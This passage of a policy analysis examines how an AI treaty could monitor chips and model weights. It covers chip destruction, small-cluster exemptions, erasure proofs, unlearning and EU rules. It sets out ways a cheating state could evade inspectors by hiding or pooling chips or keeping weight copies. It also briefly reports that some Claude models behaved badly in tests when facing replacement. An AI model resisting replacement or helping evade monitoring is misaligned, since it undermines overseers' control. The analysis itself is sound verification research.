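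This dispute matters less for monitoring than for accounting. Princeton CITP reasons that a chip's value approaches zero once the electricity to run it costs more than its output sells for. A government that wanted a forbidden model might still run such chips, because it would not be selling the output and would be paying for secrecy as well as computation. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's speed. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 days, even if their rental price had fallen to almost nothing. There is also demand for such chips outside legal channels, and Fortune (2025) expects the black market to keep filling China's shortfall.

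Broken chips are still a concern, though a smaller one. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, found that the chips' memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of their hardware, so many failed chips presumably still contain good memory. That memory could be worth salvaging because only two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips use, but removing it intact is hard.

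The Delta study also projects that large systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. A site with 100,000 H100s would need at least 5,000 spare chips, which at full speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days. Inspectors who ignored spare chips would therefore miss enough hardware for a forbidden run.

### Destroyed chips

Under both versions of the MIRI treaty, a chip in a monitored cluster would leave monitoring only when it is destroyed. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would register every cluster above the size limit, with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Broken or unwanted chips would stay on the register as if they worked. Inspectors would have to approve the method of destruction and oversee it, and a certificate would record it.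 Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission.

The two texts differ in some of the details:

| Matter | Text on the book's website | Paper of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body (CTB) |
| A broken or surplus chip counts as working | "until the ISIA certifies they are destroyed" | "until the CTB coordinates certification of their destruction" |
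| Moving a chip to another site | 14 days' notice, and the ISIA must have a chance to observe | 14 days' notice, and the CTB must approve |
| A closed or converted chip factory | Monitoring ends if the work is done "to the satisfaction of the ISIA" | Monitoring ends if the work is "done satisfactorily" |
| Yearly chip production | No cap in the article on factories | The Executive Council may impose a cap |

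Neither text defines destruction. Both also accept "rendering permanently inoperable" and leave the methods to an annex that nobody has written. Inspectors would have to decide, for example, whether drilling a hole through the processor is enough if the memory beside it survives. Neither text covers chips that are burned in a fire or stolen, and read literally, the rule would keep them on the register permanently. The nuclear system has had to fill this gap because material does get irretrievably lost.

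Scher and colleagues want the paper's production cap to leave room for replacing aging chips while preventing a country from stockpiling them. Certificates of destruction would also be the natural evidence that a replacement is due. That would encourage owners to report failed chips promptly, but it would also give a cheating state another reason to overstate how many had failed, much as the operator of a reprocessing plant might overstate the plutonium in its waste.

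Rival states have been willing to give up valuable weapons under inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors monitor the destruction of stockpiles, and states must declare their former weapons factories. States have declared 97, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each, and the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections of each other in the first few years.

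Chips would be a different kind of job, mainly because there are so many of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023. At Bader's failure rate of 9% a year, about 360,000 of those chips would fail annually, or roughly a thousand a day. Chips are also much easier to hide than missiles, because a chip would fit in a briefcase. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could not enter former missile plants, but at the gates they could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

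Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction instead of watching every chip. Suppose a country reports 100,000 dead H100s in a year, but 1,000 of them secretly work, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. If inspectors pick 300 at random and test them before destruction, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one working chip. If only 16 work, inspectors would need to test about 17,000 for the same chance. Missing those 16 matters less, since both drafts let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring. These figures hold only if inspectors choose the sample themselves and can tell a dead chip from one that someone has temporarily disabled.

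Neither version of the MIRI treaty orders anyone to scrap a working chip. Owners may keep chips in monitored data centers and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, or sell them within the treaty's member states, where approval is the default. The losses would fall on people who wanted to sell chips outside the member states or strip old ones for parts. Scrapping working chips would be expensive at 2026 prices. In a discussion of chips too insecure to monitor, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

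Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. Its great advantage is that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring instead so that people could keep using today's AI.

The rule for factories is looser than the rule for chips, because monitoring can end without anyone destroying the machines. The only remaining control is that nobody may sell or transfer them without authorization. That is weaker than the IAEA's test for closed plants and the 1987 missile treaty, which kept inspectors at former production sites for years. Some monitoring of that kind seems justified for a converted chip factory that still has its lithography machines, at least until converting it back would take a long time.

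### Small holdings

Dilution fits computing power a little better than consumption does. Chips can be spread so thinly that no single owner has enough for a dangerous training run. Both versions of the MIRI treaty use this idea by exempting clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The table gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need if each chip ran without interruption at 990 trillion operations a second.

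| H100s | Reporting line for new models (10²² FLOP) | Ban on post-training (10²³ FLOP) | Ban on new models (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The drafters justify the 16-chip line partly by the two years in the last column. But an owner who downloads a powerful open-weight model could pass the 10²³ post-training limit on an exempt cluster in about ten weeks. The paper's explanation of the line covers only the other two thresholds. It says the line may need to be lowered, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. According to a note in the If Anyone Builds It text, the book had already used that figure as a clearly safe limit. Eight chips would need about five months to reach the post-training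 limit and four years to reach the threshold for the ban on new models.

A more serious problem is that dilution is easier to reverse for chips than for uranium. A state would have to process thousands of tonnes of cement waste to get enough uranium for a bomb, but someone could assemble 1,000 H100s from 63 exempt sets of 16 in a building with enough power. The chips would need no extraction and would work as well as before. They would cost a little over $30 million at 2025 prices. Under the treaty's definition of a cluster, chips count together if they are in the same place or work together over a network, so the 63 sets would lose their exemption once pooled. Inspectors would still have to find out that someone had pooled them.

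Computing power can be pooled without moving any chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread one training run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model together over the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates how a company could spread a run across a dozen sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total, though it expects companies to build very large single sites first.

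Community projects are far smaller, but they may matter more for the MIRI limits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of the time, and concludes that they are unlikely to catch up this decade. But the proposed training ban starts far below the scale of the biggest models. The largest community projects were already above the reporting line, some were more than halfway to the ban, and their scale had grown about twentyfold a year. The biggest network then active could have reached the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. Engineers have since kept working on decentralized training, for example with *Agora* (2026), a system for pretraining language models over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute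 Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a limit on cluster size is not enough to secure the training ban, and recommends chip registries that also record decommissioning.

The nuclear exemption has a ceiling for the whole country, but the MIRI limit applies to each cluster separately, so a country could have any number of exempt clusters. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues decided against formally registering every sale because they expect few loose chips to be left once inspectors have cataloged the large clusters, and because whistleblowers may report new clusters. More loose chips could be left than they expect if high resale prices drew old chips out of data centers and into small private holdings, although the inspectorate would have to be notified of any transfer out of a declared cluster.

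One remedy would be to separate inspection from registration. Owners of small holdings would face no inspectors, cameras or reports on what they compute, but a register would still record each sale and, eventually, the destruction of their chips. Inspectors could then notice when many small lots moved toward the same buyer, and could apply a national ceiling if the total became worrying. This would make the exemption more like the nuclear one. No draft treaty contains such an arrangement. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that a system tracking chips from manufacture to destruction could leave out users of small quantities altogether.

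Any registry that reached further down would affect people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which itself proposes a registry, acknowledges that manufacturers make millions of these chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian and commercial uses. It adds that some countries would need money or technical help to take part, and that a registry without regular checks could become symbolic.

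Scher and colleagues reply that their limit spares nearly everyone. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, and a few old game consoles would not exceed it. A business with a somewhat larger cluster might have to move it into a monitored data center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. They defend continuous inspection of private companies by pointing to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors, and to slaughterhouses, which may not operate without inspectors on site. These replies are good for a limit of 16 chips, but they would be weaker if falling training requirements pushed the limit down to hardware that universities, hospitals and small firms commonly own.

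Registering chips at manufacture would shift much of the work away from users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen factories able to make the relevant chips as of 2023, and compares a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction with the accounting of nuclear material. A chip would enter the register before its first sale, and its owner would only have to report when it changed hands or reached the end of its life. Registration at manufacture would not cover the millions of chips already sold. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could trace the owners and locations of many of these chips, but expect this to be difficult.

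## Can model weights be destroyed beyond recovery?

Weights are harder to get rid of than plutonium or chips, partly because they take up so little room. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a single drive, and a 400-gigabit-per-second data center link could carry it in 20 seconds. A copy works exactly as well as the original, so inspectors who watch a developer delete one file still have to worry about other copies.

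A developer who wanted monitoring of a model to end might claim that a particular device no longer holds the weights, that no copy exists anywhere, or that nobody can recreate the model's capabilities. Inspectors could check the claim about one device fairly well, but they could rarely establish that no copy exists. For most models, the claim that nobody can recreate their capabilities would be false.

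### Wiping a device

Companies and governments routinely wipe storage devices before selling or scrapping them. In the United States, they usually follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced NIST's 2014 advice in September 2025, is for organizations setting up programs to dispose of sensitive data. NIST defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", a relative test much like the IAEA's "practicably irrecoverable".

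In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguished three methods:

| Method | What the owner does | Who might still recover the data | The device afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage with ordinary write commands, or resets the device | Possibly a well-equipped laboratory | Usable |
| Purge | Uses stronger techniques, such as a drive's built-in erase commands | Nobody, even with the best current laboratory techniques | Often reusable |
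| Destroy | Melts, burns or dissolves the device, for example | Nobody, even with the best current laboratory techniques | Useless |

Overwriting can miss data because many drives have more storage than their users can address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but the user can address only 900. Shooting a hole through a drive may also leave parts of it readable in a laboratory. The draft recommends shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much data in a small area. Any treaty rule on destroying drives would need this level of detail. For weights, drives matter more than chips, because the fast memory on an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off.

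The quickest form of purging is cryptographic erase. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and the owner destroys the key, which takes a fraction of a second however large the file is. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. For rented cloud storage this may be the only option, because the customer can't get at the physical drives. It is safe only if the drive was encrypting before the data arrived and the owner destroys every copy of the key, including backups. The owner has to destroy a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of a terabyte of weights, but the key is even easier to copy.

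All of this advice is written for an owner who wants to erase the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that the organization knows where its data is, and their draft includes a sample certificate for recording the work. A rival government would want evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty.

### Proving that memory is empty

A proof of secure erasure provides such evidence for a single device. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with data of the verifier's choosing, which leaves no room for anything else:

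1. The verifier sends random numbers, or a short seed from which the device calculates numbers that look random.
2. The device writes them to all of its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of locations chosen at random. It allows so little time that the device can't recalculate the numbers or fetch them from another machine.
4. The verifier compares the answers with the correct ones.

If a server with 15 terabytes of storage secretly keeps a one-terabyte model, one fifteenth of the numbers are missing, so each question has a one-in-fifteen chance of exposing the model. The chance that it goes undetected through 100 questions is (14/15)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

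Perito and Tsudik proposed the first memory-erasure protocol in 2010, as a way to clear malware from cheap devices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) compared seven protocols on three small processors, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. They found the protocols practical, although slow devices could take several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. Most of the older protocols assume that the device can't get outside help during the test. Protocols published in 2024 drop that assumption by timing the replies, but they may guarantee less than full erasure. In one example with eight kilobytes of memory, the guarantee covers 90%. On a 15-terabyte server, the remaining 10% would be enough to hold the whole model.

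Engineers at Amodo Design have since tried the idea, first on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and then on Nvidia H200 AI chips, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*. Sending enough random data to fill the 500 terabytes in a full rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, so the team had the device generate the data from a seed. Each number is a hash, a short scrambled value calculated from earlier numbers in a long chain. To recover a deleted number, the device must redo much of the chain.

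The deadline for a reply has to be too short for that. The test processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, and samdorey assumes that a reply may take up to one millisecond, so a cheat could calculate 40,900 hashes before the deadline. The team arranged the chain so that recovering any number the verifier might ask for took at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds.

This protection is slow because the device must calculate many numbers that it later discards. With one long chain, filling 130 gibibytes of memory would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections with shorter chains made it much faster, and samdorey estimates that one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. In a test, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so a system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more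 than 24 hours.

A device can't erase everything, because it needs some software to run the test. samdorey thinks the remainder can be kept under one gibibyte. A trillion-parameter model is more than 900 times that size, so the remainder could hold only a tiny fraction of the weights, though it could easily hold a key. A bigger limitation is that the whole system has to be wiped at once, since data could otherwise move between parts. For a cluster, that means taking every machine out of service together.

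Even a perfect proof of erasure shows only that the device held nothing else when it answered. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that preventing laboratory recovery of older data is a separate goal, which such a proof doesn't achieve. If the owner has no further use for a drive, melting it is simpler and more certain. Proofs of erasure are more useful when the owner wants to keep expensive machines, for example when a data center moves from restricted to permitted work. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats such wipes as an optional addition to monitoring a data center's network traffic.

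### Accounting for every copy

Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of the problem. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, changes her mind, and wants proof that he deleted it before he got the key. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that if the encrypted message is ordinary data, Bob's certificate can convince her only that he deleted one copy, because anyone can copy ordinary information. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for encrypted files on a dishonest server.

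*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes a way for a recipient to prove that they have deleted an encrypted message. The message is encoded in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. The recipient has to measure the states to produce a certificate of deletion, and the measurement ruins them. This is little help with weights, because the method protects a message that the recipient has never been able to read, and a developer has had the weights in readable form since training.

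That leaves continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of monitoring. Inspectors will also rely on it for spent fuel in a closed repository. For weights, the record would have to start when the training run saves its first checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can resume. It would then have to cover every device that could read the weights, and every way out of the building, until someone destroyed the last copy. Even if the chance of a copy leaving unnoticed were only one in ten thousand each day, the chance that at least one had left would be about 10% after three years. Nuclear inspectors who lose track of a canister can sometimes find it and measure it again, but inspectors who lost track of a model for an afternoon could find the original in place and still not know whether someone had copied it.

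Cankaya gives the example of a rule requiring developers to register a fingerprint of every checkpoint with an independent body, without revealing the checkpoint. Inspectors would then know which files they had to account for, but not how many copies of each existed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between a data center and the outside world. A device would fingerprint all the traffic and send the verifier only the fingerprints, while the owner stored the data. The verifier could later pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

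Random checks work well against repeated cheating, but weights need to leave only once. An agreement that relied on continuity of knowledge would therefore have to examine every large transfer. It would also need guards. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring and the search for undeclared data centers out of their design. In his working draft, Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters or leaves, including which devices they handle. He considers physical monitoring necessary for the foreseeable future because no seal or sensor can yet be trusted on its own against a capable state.

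These are designs, and their authors say that important parts still need engineering and testing. They also focus on places with many AI chips. Baker and colleagues limit their six layers of verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a stored model uses none. Whistleblowers and interviews could still reveal a copy, although Baker and colleagues note that the value of these methods depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and keeping a file takes far fewer people than running a secret data center.

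A regime could do better if readable weights never left the chips. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on building enforcement into AI hardware, includes a rule that chips export weights only in encrypted form. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends early work on loading models onto chips in a way that provably keeps the weights confidential. If the keys had only ever existed inside known hardware, destroying them would make every copy unreadable. This would apply cryptographic erase to a model instead of a drive, and it seems the most promising route to a credible claim about all copies. It depends on hardware that a hostile government can't break into, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough.

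None of this helps with models that already exist. Nobody kept an unbroken record of their weights, so a claim that no copy remains would rest on the developer's word and whatever intelligence services could find out.

### Rebuilding a deleted model

Even if every copy were gone, the developer could train the model again. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in three and a half days at full speed, or in ten or eleven days at a more realistic third of that speed. The developer would need the training data, the code and a record of the settings, but these, like the weights, are files that anyone can copy. Its engineers would also remember much of what worked.

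Deleting the weights therefore causes only a short delay unless something else prevents a new run. Inspectors who want to know whether someone could recreate a model would learn more by monitoring large clusters than by watching drives being erased. The delay also shrinks as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a run that takes ten days now would take about a day on the same chips in two years.

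The IAEA's test for whether nuclear material is irrecoverable compares recovering it with producing it from scratch, which makes the test hard to apply to model weights. By that standard, a deleted model would count as irrecoverable once retraining it cost less than searching for a surviving copy. Cheaper retraining would therefore make the test easier to pass while increasing the danger. The comparison makes sense for weights only while a limit on training makes retraining difficult.

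A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an old one, and the new model learns to do much of what the old one could. In 2023, a Stanford team built a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600 by training a small Meta model further on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Alpaca could not match the best systems of its day, and a distilled model usually falls short of the original in some respects. But deleting the original does not affect the distilled model, and anyone who saved the outputs can train another. A developer who claimed that a model's abilities were gone would also have to account for any models distilled from it.

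### Removing one thing from a model

A developer might offer to remove only the part of a model that worries people instead of deleting the whole model, which researchers call unlearning. The idea grew largely out of privacy law, which gives people in Europe and California a right to have companies delete their data. A company can delete a photograph from its database, but a model trained on the photograph may still reflect it.

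Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, describe the arithmetic. The finished weights are the starting weights plus all the small changes made during training:

θ = θ₀ + Σ Δ(e, d)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, and Δ(e, d) is the change that training example d caused on pass e through the data. The exact way to remove one example, d*, is to train again from θ₀ without it. A cheaper way is to subtract its changes from the finished weights:

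θ′ = θ − Σ Δ(e, d*)

This is only approximate, because each change depends on the weights at that moment, so without d* every later change would have been slightly different. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) builds on a compromise that divides the data into parts and trains a separate small model on each. Removing an example then requires retraining only the small models that used it, which is 2.45 to 4.63 times faster than starting over.

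A dangerous ability is harder to remove from a model than a single photograph, because it may draw on thousands of documents that also teach harmless things. Developers usually try to suppress it by adjusting the finished model, but in several experiments the ability came back easily. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues tested a leading method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text. Further training on ten examples unrelated to the hazard restored most of the hazardous abilities, which suggests the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

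Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more effective than trying to remove the knowledge afterward. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times better than earlier methods applied after training. They could still use dangerous information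 supplied in a prompt. Distillation can also help. Lee and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that had gone through unlearning, and found that the hidden ability returned much more slowly.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's best and mostly measured knowledge with test questions. They are still a strong reason not to stop monitoring a model just because its developer has suppressed an ability. Filtering and distillation are better grounds for stopping, but they produce a new model, and the old one remains until someone deletes it.

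### What a proof of unlearning proves

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model has forgotten someone's data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), Sommer, Song and colleagues had some users plant a secret pattern in their data, such as a few altered pixels, together with a false label. A model that has learned from the data gives the false label whenever it sees the pattern. After asking for deletion, the users check whether the pattern still produces that label. When 5% of users took part and each altered half of their data, 30 questions were enough to push the chances of wrongly concluding that the data had been deleted, or that it had been kept, each below one in a thousand. Sommer and colleagues claim this only for the model that users can question, and do not try to show that the company has erased the data from its other computers.

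Inspecting the weights is less reliable. A developer can arrive at the same weights with or without a particular training example, because other examples can have nearly the same effect. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore ask the developer to prove what it did. The developer first proves cryptographically that it trained the model on a particular dataset. When someone requests deletion, it proves that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the example is missing from the new dataset. Later updates need proofs too, or the developer could put the example back.

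The guarantee has several limits. A developer could add the same data again under another user's name, a problem that Eisenhofer and colleagues leave open. They tested their method only on linear and logistic regression and small neural networks, which are far smaller than a model with a trillion parameters. Weng and colleagues use a protected area inside an Intel processor instead of pure cryptography, but the widely used version gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory. They also note that a dishonest company can keep several models, prove that one has forgotten the data, and continue serving customers with another, so their scheme also checks which model produces the answers.

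A proof of unlearning can show an inspectorate that the developer ran an agreed training procedure, but not that the procedure removed a dangerous ability. If the procedure only hides the ability, the proof will still be valid. The proof also applies to one line of models, so it does not cover an older copy saved before the procedure.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models. Weng and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's data protection regulator have both taken the view that deleting someone's data can require retraining the model or deleting it. The best-known early case is Everalbum, a photo storage company that the FTC accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models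 and algorithms it had built with users' photos and videos. It then had to send the FTC a sworn written statement confirming the deletion.

A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. It also agreed to tell third parties to do the same, since copies can spread beyond the company.

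In each case the FTC relied mainly on what the company told it, backed by powers to demand records and interview staff. That is reasonable for a domestic regulator, because an executive who lies risks prison, employees can report the lie, and a photo app's old face recognition model is hardly worth the risk. A government that had promised a rival to destroy a powerful model would face no comparable court and would have much more to gain from keeping the model. Unless someone else can check the deletion, the same weakness would affect any rule that ends a developer's duties when it deletes a model, including the secure deletion provision in the European code of practice.

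### Reasons to keep weights

Deletion can also destroy things people need, and the most awkward loss for a monitoring regime is evidence. In the designs by Cankaya and his colleagues, a verifier checks a declared computation by having a secure facility rerun it, which requires the model. Once the developer deletes the model, nobody can repeat old tests of its abilities or settle a later dispute about what it did. The owner must also store the recorded traffic for as long as the agreement requires. If that traffic includes the weights, the verification rules conflict with the deletion rules. Chandramouli and Hibbard raise a similar problem for American agencies, advising them to consult records officers before wiping anything because the law may require the agencies to keep it.

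Researchers also want old models, which they use to repeat earlier findings, trace how a harmful tendency developed, and test whether methods such as unlearning work.

Some developers have promised to keep their models' weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave as reasons that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, that some users valued particular models, and that research on past models was still useful. It also said that models might have interests that matter morally. A treaty that required Anthropic to delete a retired model would force it to break that promise.

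The nuclear category of "retained waste", which stays in storage under safeguards, would fit this situation. A developer could keep one encrypted copy of a retired model and delete the rest. The key would be split between the parties so that neither could open the file alone, and they could agree in advance on what would justify opening it, such as a dispute over an old test result. The model would remain under monitoring, but it would need much less monitoring than a model in daily use.

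## Does a model leave monitoring when equally capable models are freely available?

Developers cannot show that every copy of an existing model is gone, but they might not have to. If anyone can download a better model for free, a thief gains little by stealing the weaker one, and a government gains little by hiding a copy. By that reasoning, a model may leave monitoring once it adds little to what people can already obtain, however many copies survive.

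The IAEA's waste limits partly follow this logic, because they depend on whether extracting material from waste is harder than producing new material. The American debate over surplus plutonium produced a purer version of the idea, and European rules on AI models now contain several such versions.

### Plutonium no better than spent fuel

In the early 1990s the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads, which left them with tens of tonnes of plutonium that neither needed. Plutonium is hard to destroy, so American scientists had to decide how much protection was enough. Their answer was the "spent fuel standard", which dates from the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994). A later National Academies report defines the standard by size, weight, radiation and content of fissile material (the kind that can sustain a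 chain reaction). Together these should make the plutonium no more attractive to a thief than ordinary spent fuel from commercial reactors.

Spent fuel from commercial reactors around the world already contained far more plutonium than the two governments wanted to get rid of. Once the surplus was as hard to steal and extract as the plutonium in that fuel, a thief would have no reason to prefer it. Making the surplus even harder to steal or extract would achieve little unless someone also dealt with the spent fuel.

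The National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* discusses two ways to meet that standard. Operators could seal the plutonium in small cans inside larger canisters of intensely radioactive waste, or they could make it into reactor fuel and use it once in a commercial reactor. Besides theft, the study also covers the risk that the original owners might put the plutonium back into weapons, and that even if they didn't, other countries might suspect them of keeping that option open.

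Plutonium that met the standard was still subject to supervision. It was on a par with spent fuel, which is itself guarded and, in most countries, stays under IAEA safeguards even after burial. Governments could use the comparison to decide when to stop adding protection, while monitoring could continue.

Anyone can download an openly published model for free, with no guards or radiation to stop them. If a closed model is no better, the case for ending its monitoring is therefore stronger than it was for plutonium. But the plutonium standard used a reference that was itself hard to steal. With AI models, the reference is whatever someone has chosen to publish, possibly without anyone having decided that it was safe.

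### When European companies may stop guarding weights

The EU's AI Act classes roughly the most capable models on the European market as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these requirements. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, hosts a copy of the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which includes ten commitments and a statement by the drafters.

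Commitment 6 requires a company that signs to protect its model against thieves that the company specifies. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For unreleased weights, the company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy. It also encrypts the files, sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, and limits who can enter the data center.

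These duties last until the company releases the weights for public download or securely deletes them. A model is exempt from the start if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a company safety framework that restates the exemption in the same terms.

On a literal reading, a model that only equals the best downloadable one still needs protection, because a model that ties is not "inferior". One better downloadable model, from any company in any country, is enough for the exemption. Because the comparison is between single versions, a cut-down version of a company's model might be exempt while the full version is not.

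The text does not define secure deletion, which would be very hard to prove for every copy. It also does not specify which capabilities to compare or how to measure them. No one outside the company has to agree before the exemption applies. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives a report on the company's security measures by the time the model goes on sale. But Commitment 6 includes nothing like the IAEA's formal determination that safeguards on a batch of waste may end.

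Under Commitment 6 the owner does the watching, so the commitment is not strictly monitoring. It still matters for monitoring because the register of copies is close to the record an outside inspector would need. A company that stops keeping the register permanently breaks continuity of knowledge.

### A voluntary code

Companies choose whether to sign the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have all published the weights of strong models, are not on the list.

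The AI Act binds any company that puts such a model on the European market, whether or not it signs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from August 2026, although models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act, according to the code's opening text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month). A company that stopped guarding a model because of the exemption in Commitment 6 could presumably still be found in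 breach of the Act.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code's second, more careful comparison lets a company do less testing and reporting on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, judged separately for each type of risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out, or have been through the full risk assessment and had its report received by the AI Office. The company must also know the model well, which the code assumes is true of the company's own models. For anyone else's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights, so downloadable weights alone would not be enough. Finally, there must be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

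The company then has to show that the new model:

- creates no materially different way for the harm to come about
- scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on tests of both general ability and the specific danger
- has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and what it doesn't know about the reference. In return, it can skip independent outside evaluations for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the report updates it would otherwise send every six months for its most capable models.

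If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. That is a better template for a monitoring agreement than Commitment 6, which has no comparable procedure for reopening a case. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which seems to prevent small increases in ability from adding up through a chain of models, each serving as the reference for the next.

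### Leaving the class of "most advanced" models

Under the Act, a model's classification depends on how it compares with the most advanced models, including closed ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

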